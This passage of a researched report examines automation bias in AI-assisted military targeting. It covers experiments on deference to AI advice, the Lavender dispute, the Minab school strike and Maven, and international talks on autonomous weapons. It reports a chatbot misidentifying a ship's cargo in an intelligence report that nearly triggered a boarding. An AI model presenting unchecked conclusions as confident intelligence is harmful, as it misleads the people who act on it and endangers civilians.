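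Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. It made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. The comparable civilians paid almost no attention to how well the adviser had been tested.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes courses on AI, may explain the cadets' better results. The cadets knew more about AI and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. But neither a person's background in AI nor their attitude to it predicted who would follow wrong advice after the researchers controlled for which group the person was in. The cause could instead be military training in general, or the kind of student West Point admits.

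Skill may also explain some of the gap between the groups. The civilians got only 52 per cent right in practice, when guessing would have given them about 50. People who cannot tell two aircraft apart have good reason to listen to an adviser. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The study provides little evidence about officers at war. The cadets were students who volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They did the test in 2025, whereas the civilians had done it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Participants were in no danger, and their mistakes killed no one. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants always answered before any advice arrived. It cannot show how well an exhausted officer would check the two-hundredth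 target of a shift, perhaps with less than three minutes for each.

### A little knowledge

The 702 civilians came from a larger survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in countries including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about the right amount.

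The results followed that curve. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them trust AI advice more, and further study could then make them more careful.

However, Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, even though changing one's mind is the right response to good advice. Better-informed people may have switched less because they spotted bad advice or because they were stubborn, and the curve doesn't show which. It is also weak evidence about real experts, since only 25 participants got full marks on both of the survey's questions about AI.

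People also seemed to tolerate limited testing more readily in a machine than in a person. When the adviser was described as extensively tested, participants switched most often for a human analyst. When it was described as still in testing, they switched more often for the algorithm. Armed forces that rush new software into service could therefore have staff who trust it before testing has shown it to be reliable.

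### Advice from a random robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which deference was much higher. The researchers told participants they were directing drone strikes and reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each image showed whether it contained enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot warned at the start that it could make mistakes. Its opinions were random, and participants weren't told during the task which answers were right.

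| | Experiment in a laboratory | Experiment online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Random advice did so much damage because the participants' first answers were usually right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. When it happened to agree, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although random agreement is no evidence that they were right.

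The participants' willingness to switch was more reasonable than it looks, because anyone who believes that a machine is more accurate than they are should switch when the two disagree. Suppose a participant expects to be right 72 per cent of the time and thinks the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. When they disagree, only one of them can be right. The probability that only the robot is right is 0.80 × 0.28 = 0.224, and the probability that only the participant is right is 0.72 × 0.20 = 0.144, so the robot is right in about 61 per cent of disagreements. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, but they had no evidence that the robot was better.

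An approver in a headquarters may be in much the same position. If nobody reports which past targets were wrong, the approver cannot learn how much to trust the software, and may rely on its reputation instead.

Participants still showed some hesitation. They were less likely to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies, which Holbrook and colleagues attribute to reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. They were also somewhat better at resisting the robot when their first answer had been right. Making the robot look and talk like a person had only a small effect.

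Holbrook and colleagues chose a memory test that left people unsure, with no second look at the evidence, and did not try to imitate real targeting. The West Point cadets could check the AI's advice against a picture, which may be one reason they resisted it much better. The two sets of results are compatible if people defer to the AI mainly when they cannot check its advice.

Advice can also influence what people value, even when the facts stay the same. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which saving more civilians meant losing more soldiers and more lives overall. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those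 30 changed again.

The robot swayed 20 of its 41 cadets and the human adviser 10 of 21, so the two were about equally persuasive. No control group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. In the earlier model of a commander deciding whether to fire, advice usually changes *p*, the estimated chance that the target is lawful, but these cadets seem to have changed *C*, the weight they gave to harming civilians.

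### What deference does to a second check

In the earlier example of hostile and civilian vehicles, the software produced 45 correct alerts and 50 wrong ones, and a reviewer who judged each alert independently removed nearly all the wrong ones. Now suppose the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the software at first but then defers to it.

| How often the reviewer gives way | Correct alerts approved | Wrong alerts approved | Share of approved alerts that are correct |
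|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 41 | 2 or 3 | 94% |
| In 10 per cent of disagreements | 41 | 7 | 85% |
| In 60 per cent of disagreements | 43 | 31 | 58% |
| Always | 45 | 50 | 47% |

The 10 per cent deference rate is a rough estimate for the West Point cadets, who abandoned a right answer in about 20 of some 200 trials in which the AI contradicted it. The 60 per cent rate is close to what Holbrook and colleagues found. As deference increases to 60 per cent, the number of wrong alerts that get through rises from 2 or 3 to 31, although the reviewer's eyesight and knowledge are the same in every row.

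People who approve real targets may defer to software more than participants in experiments do. Kahn and colleagues and Holbrook and colleagues asked participants for an answer before giving them advice, so they had already formed a view. Someone working through a list of proposed targets sees the software's answer first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. Such measures reduced excessive trust in an earlier experiment about planning healthy meals. In a headquarters, they would take up some of the time the software was meant to save.

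Better software does not necessarily solve the problem. A 2016 research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Reviewers who rarely see a mistake have little reason to keep looking for one. If software is wrong once in 1,000 targets and a reviewer checks 50 a day, the reviewer will come across a mistake about once every 20 days.

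### Lavender

The best-known dispute over whether people really review a machine's targets concerns Lavender, the Israeli software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing interviews with intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. According to Keating, the central allegation is that early in the war its reviewers often acted as a "rubber stamp", although they had evidence that up to 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong.

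One of the magazine's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man. Such a check would catch an error if a woman had been using a suspected militant's phone, but not if the software had wrongly marked a man. A longer review would not have caught that second error either if the reviewer had checked only the target's sex.

The Israeli military denied the report. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and not a list of operatives approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

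Later reporting has shifted attention from the reviewers to their commanders. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the claim that people had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders chose to accept. Outsiders can't settle this because they haven't seen the records of individual reviews. The accounts are also partly compatible, since a commander can accept weak evidence while some reviewers hurry and others take their time.

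Where commanders set the confidence cut-off can matter more than any single approval, and an average error rate can hide its effect. Suppose software gives everyone a score, and commanders first consider only the 10,000 people with the highest scores, of whom 500 (5 per cent) are civilians. They then lower the cut-off to include 20,000 people, of whom 2,000 (10 per cent) are civilians. The overall error rate has risen by only 5 percentage points, but 1,500 (15 per cent) of the 10,000 people they added are civilians. A reviewer who sees one name at a time may never learn that the cut-off has moved.

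If the later reporting is right, people did exercise judgement in Gaza, but they exercised much of it before any particular name appeared on a screen. That makes the commanders more responsible, but it does not help a wrongly marked man unless the reviewer knows enough to disagree with the software and has the authority to stop the strike.

### A report about a Chinese ship

Automation bias can also enter the targeting cycle long before anyone approves an attack. One example is the false report of nuclear parts on a Chinese ship that American forces prepared to board in spring 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident on CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

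Other summaries of CNN's story describe AI's role in more detail than Keating's does. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's cargo manifest. In *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, the commentator Brittiney V (2026) adds that the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts, and that the analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report.

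The report circulated widely in the armed forces. According to CNN's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the report and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. The story rests on anonymous sources.

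Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it properly, but probably not the officers who acted on the report. If they did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, they were trusting the analyst and the report's format, and had no reason to watch for a machine's mistake. Training the officers to question AI would not have helped unless the report had revealed that AI was involved.

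Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their information was. She said that with AI it is "so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and harder to see where the data came from.

The incident is also evidence for human review, because people stopped the operation. They did so by checking what the report was based on instead of judging whether it sounded convincing. They also had time to check, since a cargo ship cannot go far in an hour. A false report about a mobile launcher might have led to a strike before anyone checked its basis.

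More such reports seem likely. Hegseth's AI strategy is meant to give leading models to three million military and civilian staff, many of whom will be beginners. According to The Jerusalem Post, officials told CNN that AI tools and safety standards vary across the government.

### Can a human in the loop secure control?

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, anticipated much of this in 2018. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* sets out his argument. Most people in a modern battle do not see the enemy directly. Radars, satellites and drones send data to computers, which combine it and show the result on a screen. If the person who must approve an attack knows only what the system displays, they cannot check the system independently.

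In one of the article's examples, software mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers. An approver who sees only the label "insurgent" and can't look at the original video or ask someone nearby will agree, however careful and humane they are.

People who supervise machines may also be unprepared when they have to take over. In 2009 a faulty sensor reading caused the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 to switch off over the Atlantic. The junior pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Military operators may be no better prepared, since many are newly trained 18-year-olds or officers who change jobs too often to become experts.

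Danzig is right that a person's presence does not guarantee control, but the force of his argument depends on what else the person can see. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan stopped firing because they saw the bright clothes for themselves. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship checked the basis for the report. On the Vincennes, by contrast, closer attention to the computer's altitude readings might have saved the airliner. Relying on a machine's data is most dangerous when the data are wrong and the approver has no other source.

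*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, goes further than Danzig and claims that oversight by a human on the loop "collapses under realistic operational conditions". The experiments do not support so strong a claim. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice more than nine times in ten when they could check it, but nobody has published a comparable test of officers reviewing real targets under pressure. Danzig wanted engineers to build in safeguards from the start, independent teams to look for failures, and governments to discuss the risks with their rivals.

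Armed forces could test whether their own approvers are judging by adding targets known to be wrong to a reviewer's list, provided that headquarters removed any the reviewer approved before those targets reached a weapon. Airports run a similar test when they occasionally insert a false image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener notices. Counting rejections alone would not be enough, because a careful reviewer and a careless one can reject the same number of targets. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 100. A perfect reviewer would have stopped all 100 wrongful attacks, while one who rejected every tenth target without looking would have stopped about 10 and discarded about 90 lawful targets.

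## What went wrong in the Minab school strike?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, about an hour after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. Some people say software would have caught the mistake, while others say it helped cause it. The Pentagon maintains that commanders, not software, decide on every strike, so the case also tests how much protection human approval gives.

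### The strike and the dead

The strike happened at about 10:45, according to the provincial governor, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that missiles hit the school twice, a short time apart. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the first missile hit the lower floor, children moved upstairs, and the second missile hit the upper floor. A third missile probably landed nearby, according to Just Security.

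Early counts of the dead were higher than later ones. In March the Inquirer reported at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media gave 168, a figure the Associated Press was still quoting in September in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child.

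The UN mission's figure is close to the prosecutor's. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) puts it at more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children. The Associated Press reports that the mission's findings cover at least 178 deaths in two strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, but does not make clear whether they were the UN's own investigators. These sources may agree partly because they repeat the same figures, which Reuters attributes to Iranian officials.

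The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at rather than straying from the naval base next door. American forces may still not have known that children were inside. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes the mission's argument that they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead without checking properly. The mission calls this recklessness, and *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes its view that the failure went "beyond mere negligence".

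After the Kunduz hospital attack in 2015, the American commander avoided the term "war crime" because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The mission's reasoning implies that good intentions are no defence for someone who knowingly takes such a risk. But recklessness depends on what American officers knew, and the mission had little access to that information. It worked from interviews, images and munitions analysis, and Shalev reports that the US government did not answer the mission's three letters. The State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible.

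Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded more narrowly in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. This charge is easier to support because it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. A check that takes a few minutes is feasible for a building that has stood in the same place for years.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard navy base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. According to Bloomberg's September investigation, the walls and separate entrances were finished in 2017. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) describes a commercial image from 2018 that shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Erfan, a commentator hostile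 to the Trump administration, summarizes Bloomberg's findings in detail, but the article's headline overstates them.

The school had a public website, according to a Reuters investigation cited in *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, a copy of a Military Times article. A teachers' union representative told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for children of families close to the Guard or other state institutions. That connection may explain why the school opened on the Guard's land, but it did not make the pupils lawful targets.

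In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the database planners use to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, adds that people reviewed the building several times and nobody updated its entry. The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

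The imagery used for the strike was seven years old, according to The Decoder, which cites The New York Times. That would date it to about 2019, a year after the playground markings appear in commercial pictures. If both dates are right, the old imagery may already have shown a school, unless it was too blurred to make out the markings. In that case, the reviewers may have had evidence of a school and interpreted it to fit the label "naval facility", much as the crew of the Vincennes interpreted an airliner's track to fit the label "F-14".

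In the last days of February, the military received an order for a large opening assault, and it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare describes how Maven combined radar, satellite and drone data into a single picture of the battlefield and proposed ways to attack. Maven also helped staff do their work on target lists in minutes instead of hours, but the school's entry remained unchanged throughout the process.

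### What is known, and what officials have said anonymously

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the evidence for each step varies in quality.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a working school | Satellite images, the school's website, the UN mission | Very strong |
| American missiles hit it | Video of a Tomahawk, fragments, the UN mission, testimony from the US commander | Strong, though Washington has not formally accepted blame |
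| The target database still listed it as military | Officials briefed on the inquiry, speaking to several newspapers | Probable |
| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | Unnamed sources | Plausible, but possibly from one investigation |
| Senior officers ignored warnings about old data | Three people who spoke to CNN | Uncertain |
| Staff relied too much on AI | Officials involved in the inquiry, speaking to Bloomberg | Uncertain until the evidence is public |
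| The Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff | An internal Pentagon report and testimony from the US commander | Very strong |

President Trump at first blamed Iran, which is not known to have any Tomahawk missiles. In May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified that the school strike "correlated" with an American attack. In June, Trump said nobody had done it on purpose.

The anonymous accounts mostly agree, but they may not be independent. Bloomberg reported the 2019 note, and the Los Angeles Times story that The Decoder relays seems to include Bloomberg's questions to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the target database, so both stories probably come from the same reporting. In March, an Associated Press story in Hürriyet Daily News attributed the preliminary finding that old intelligence had caused the strike to only one US official and one other person briefed on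 the inquiry.

The full report could settle some of this. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, though it had been nearly finished for months. According to Bloomberg, as summarised by Crust News, the report blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI.

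A separate intelligence review may never have got that far. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported in July that the military had delayed the review. Crust News takes the same CNN story to mean that nobody had ordered one.

### Bad records

In March, former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the Guard's compound was a deliberate target, selected in advance, and had probably been on a list that the United States built up over decades. The thousands of people who maintain such lists failed to notice or record the new walls. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare old and new images and search public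 sources for far more sites than people can.

The first half of this explanation has held up well. Every later account includes an out-of-date record, and none contains evidence that software mistook the school for a base. The site was already labelled as a base, so an algorithm did not need to recognise anything at Minab, and Maven's accuracy at telling lorries from rocks is irrelevant.

The second half is weaker because the military already had AI software in the process, and by later accounts it did not catch the error. Software might have caught it if someone had set it to look for schools on the target list, but a junior officer with a web browser might also have caught it if given the same task.

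The analyst's note also complicates the claim that human judgement failed. If the reports are right, a person looked at the site in 2019 and noticed that it had changed, but the military then lost the note in a tool that planners did not use. Similarly, in Uruzgan in 2010, a report of children reached a drone crew but went no further.

Slower review would not have helped if the reviewers had only reread the file. Suppose a reviewer who looks at a new, clear image fails to recognise a school one time in five. Three reviewers working separately from such images would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But if all three only confirm that the file lists a naval facility, they will miss the school every time. The repeated reviews of Minab seem to have been closer to this kind of check. A web search or a recent photograph might have exposed the error in minutes.

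### Too much trust in Maven

By September the emphasis had shifted, and officials involved in the unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. According to Erfan's summary, some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it raised no flag for Minab.

If that is accurate, the staff made an error of omission: they assumed the entry was sound because the software did not flag it. It is unclear whether Maven could perform that check at the time. If it could not, the staff were relying on a safeguard that did not exist.

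Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inaccuracies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats the addition as close to a confession. Companies often add safeguards after accidents they didn't cause, but the new feature suggests that such a check was technically possible and that Maven had lacked it, at least in that form.

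It also matters whether AI suggested the school as a target that day. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has shown that the school was among them, and Albergotti's sources describe a site that was probably on the list long before. Software can raise the priority of a target it didn't find, and the public accounts don't distinguish between finding targets and prioritizing them.

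If people had done the work themselves over several hours, they would have had more chances to open a recent image or wonder why a naval facility had a football pitch. But slower, more manual reviews had already missed the school, some of them probably before Maven was in wide use. Relying on Maven probably removed one more chance to catch the mistake, though there is no way to tell how good that chance was.

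### Too little time and too few people

The Pentagon opened its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023 to help commanders avoid harming civilians. The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), an Intercept article that draws on the centre's unreleased annual report. Central Command's own civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Erfan reports that no civilian-harm official looked at the Minab site before the strike, and defence officials told The Intercept that the centre's remaining staff could not investigate the strike afterwards.

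Checking 1,000 sites for 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, which is more than six 40-hour weeks for one person or about three days for ten people. Ten people could therefore have checked the first day's targets during the build-up to the war, but one person could not have checked them after the order came. The team would not have had to check every site, since a missile launcher in the desert needs less attention than a building in a town.

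The cuts cannot explain the whole failure. The wrong entry went uncorrected from 2019 to the end of 2024, before Hegseth took office, and the centre was open for part of that time. Wes Bryant, the centre's chief of civilian harm assessments until the cuts, told The Intercept that the centre now has almost no influence on operations. A defence official thought Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.

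Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. But he also said there was no excuse for a command that did not verify its intelligence.

Of the three explanations, this one gives the best reason to think that a slower process would have saved the school. Under the earlier model of waiting, a commander who is 99 per cent sure of a target, and who considers a wrongful attack nine times as bad as a missed one, should wait for better information unless the chance of losing the target is above about 9 per cent. For a fixed building, that chance is usually close to zero. Planners could have checked the site weeks before the war without giving up surprise, which matters on the first day because people and equipment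 may leave a base once the bombing starts.

According to Reuters' summary of the UN report, American forces had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That would change this calculation, because a commander can leave at any moment, so they would have had a reason to hurry. Other detailed accounts of the strike do not mention him, and his presence fits poorly with a target chosen long in advance from an old list. If the report is true, the planners had a second piece of intelligence to verify, and the mission found that they did not do so adequately.

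More time would also not have helped unless someone was willing to act on a doubt. Three people told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). American procedure includes an optional step, target vetting, in which specialists check the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has established whether Central Command asked for it. If CNN's sources are right, the military needed a rule against striking a target on old intelligence until someone had rechecked it, more than it needed a slower process.

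### More checking by software

Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI. It strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike and added more public information to the process, so that analysts can see signs of civilian life around a site. It also worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is military or civilian.

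This use of AI is easier to defend than most, because a false alarm wastes time instead of killing people. Suppose a target list contains 5,000 sites, of which 10 have become schools, clinics or homes. The software flags 9 of those 10, and also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 4,990, or about 250 sites. Only about 3 per cent of its flags are correct. That rate would be disastrous for choosing targets but may be acceptable for a check, since people can review all 259 flags in about 65 hours at 15 minutes each.

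Someone still has to do those 65 hours of work. Ten people could finish in a day, but the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team would need more than a week. Officers in a hurry might start dismissing the flags, since 97 out of 100 are wrong. They might also trust the tenth site more than before, because a program designed to find such mistakes had not flagged it. If Central Command staff did expect Maven to catch stale intelligence in February, the new feature gives them more reason to expect it and makes it more tempting to stop checking for themselves.

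The changes also do not fix the original fault. Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong entry stays wrong until a person changes it. Connecting the 2019 note to the target database would not have required AI.

The civilian-protection centre has been building its own software. In an army exercise, its AI assistant cut the time taken to assess the civilian surroundings of an operation by 97 per cent. A defence official told The Intercept that a related tool, built on Maven, gives civilians a better layer of protection. The Intercept gives no figures for how accurate the faster assessments were, and the Pentagon abandoned the database meant to track civilian harm. Without such records, the military will struggle to find out whether the new checks work.

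### The hearing in Congress

On 16 September 2026, the day before the UN mission published its findings, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI, Oliverio reports. The Minab strike partly supports their view. If the Pentagon's account of its procedures is right, a commander approved the strike, and this did not protect the school. But critics at the hearing worried most about speed, and officers working more slowly could also have approved a target whose entry had been wrong for years.

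Members of Congress had been trying since March to find out what part AI played. More than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth asking how the military was using AI to select targets. When reporters asked whether AI had a role in the school strike, his office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment. To decide whether the databases, the staffing or the software most needs fixing, Congress would have to know which image the last reviewer saw, whether Maven displayed the image's date, and whether anyone asked for the target to be vetted.

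## What rules could keep human judgement under competition?

After the Minab strike, Central Command tightened its checks on old intelligence without waiting for a law or a treaty. A state will find it harder to keep a rule that slows its attacks, or forbids some of them, when it fears that a rival has no such rule. Whether the rule lasts depends largely on whether rivals can check that the state is obeying it, and on how much the state loses by obeying it alone. Even a rule that nobody can check may survive if it puts the state at almost no disadvantage.

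### The Pentagon's own rule

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012 that the Biden administration revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

A requirement for human judgement does not mean that someone must approve each attack, though people often read it that way. American diplomats explained in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks that the appropriate level of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting, and that judgement does not require manual control. A commander who decides where, when and why to release a weapon may have exercised enough judgement, even if the weapon then picks its own targets.

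The directive does require developers to test a weapon realistically, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons both before development and before fielding. They need not review weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, or supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

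The directive's 2023 version was in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in an agreement with the Pentagon. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change to it within 30 days and to report regularly on the autonomous weapons it approves. But the directive is a policy, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it themselves. It also covers weapons rather than the software and databases used to propose targets, so it would have done little to protect the school in Minab.

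ARI wants Congress to make part of this binding. It proposes a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. It argues that Congress should act soon, because weapons gain political supporters once the Pentagon starts buying them, and troops come to depend on them.

Five seconds may be enough to notice a child beside a vehicle, but not to discover that a file is out of date. The West Point cadets had at least seven seconds to judge the shape of an aircraft's tail. The US Air Force and Army hope to reach 1,000 targets an hour. At five seconds each, that is 83 minutes of work, so two people could comply with the rule without slowing anything down.

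ARI's other proposal may do more good. Before winning a contract, a company would have to document how it tested its system, what data it used for training, and how the system is known to fail. Commanders would then know when to distrust the software, although a rival would have no way to check the documents.

### Twelve years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

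In 2023 the members told a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument", without settling whether that instrument would be binding. The group held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. At its second session in 2024, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed a draft, which he revised until the meetings ended. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 states said in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 said so a year later.

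The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, with an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch told delegates that a weapon's capabilities matter, not what its designers intended it for. It also matters who picks the targets. His explanation implies that people have chosen the targets if officers order an attack on six particular tanks beside a bridge, but that the weapon chooses if they order an attack on any tank in the valley.

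The report also calls for "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with the law. Turkey put on record that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. In its view, a weapon may act autonomously within limits that a person authorised beforehand. Under that reading, a ship that fires at anything matching the rules its crew entered last week could comply. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which is a reasonable question given Turkey's reading.

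The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) called for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. It would also have barred states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. That ban would have added little for a government that already believes its weapons are lawful.

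Three days before the vote, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft then on the table or a stronger one. A few delegations instead demanded late changes. Austria later complained that important paragraphs had disappeared, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement in practice, which might have addressed Turkey's reading. Human Rights Watch still considers the final text good enough to start negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

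The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting held the following week, where delegates said what they wanted next.

| | View of new rules | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control | More discussion |
| United States | States should clarify how existing law applies | Several years of work in expert subgroups, with voluntary exchanges about national practice |
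| China | Rules for new technology should keep developing, by consensus | A mandate that everyone accepts |
| India | Rules must not hinder research or stigmatise the technology | More deliberation |
| Austria, Panama and South Africa | The agreed elements should lead to a negotiated instrument | Negotiations |

In a 2022 working paper, China favoured banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it counted a weapon as unacceptable only if it had all five listed features, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it keeps learning on its own. A weapon with an off switch would not be banned, so China can support the prohibition without giving up anything it is likely to build.

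At a conference in Geneva in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. On 21 November, members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports. It is still unclear whether any accord will be binding.

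### Going around the veto

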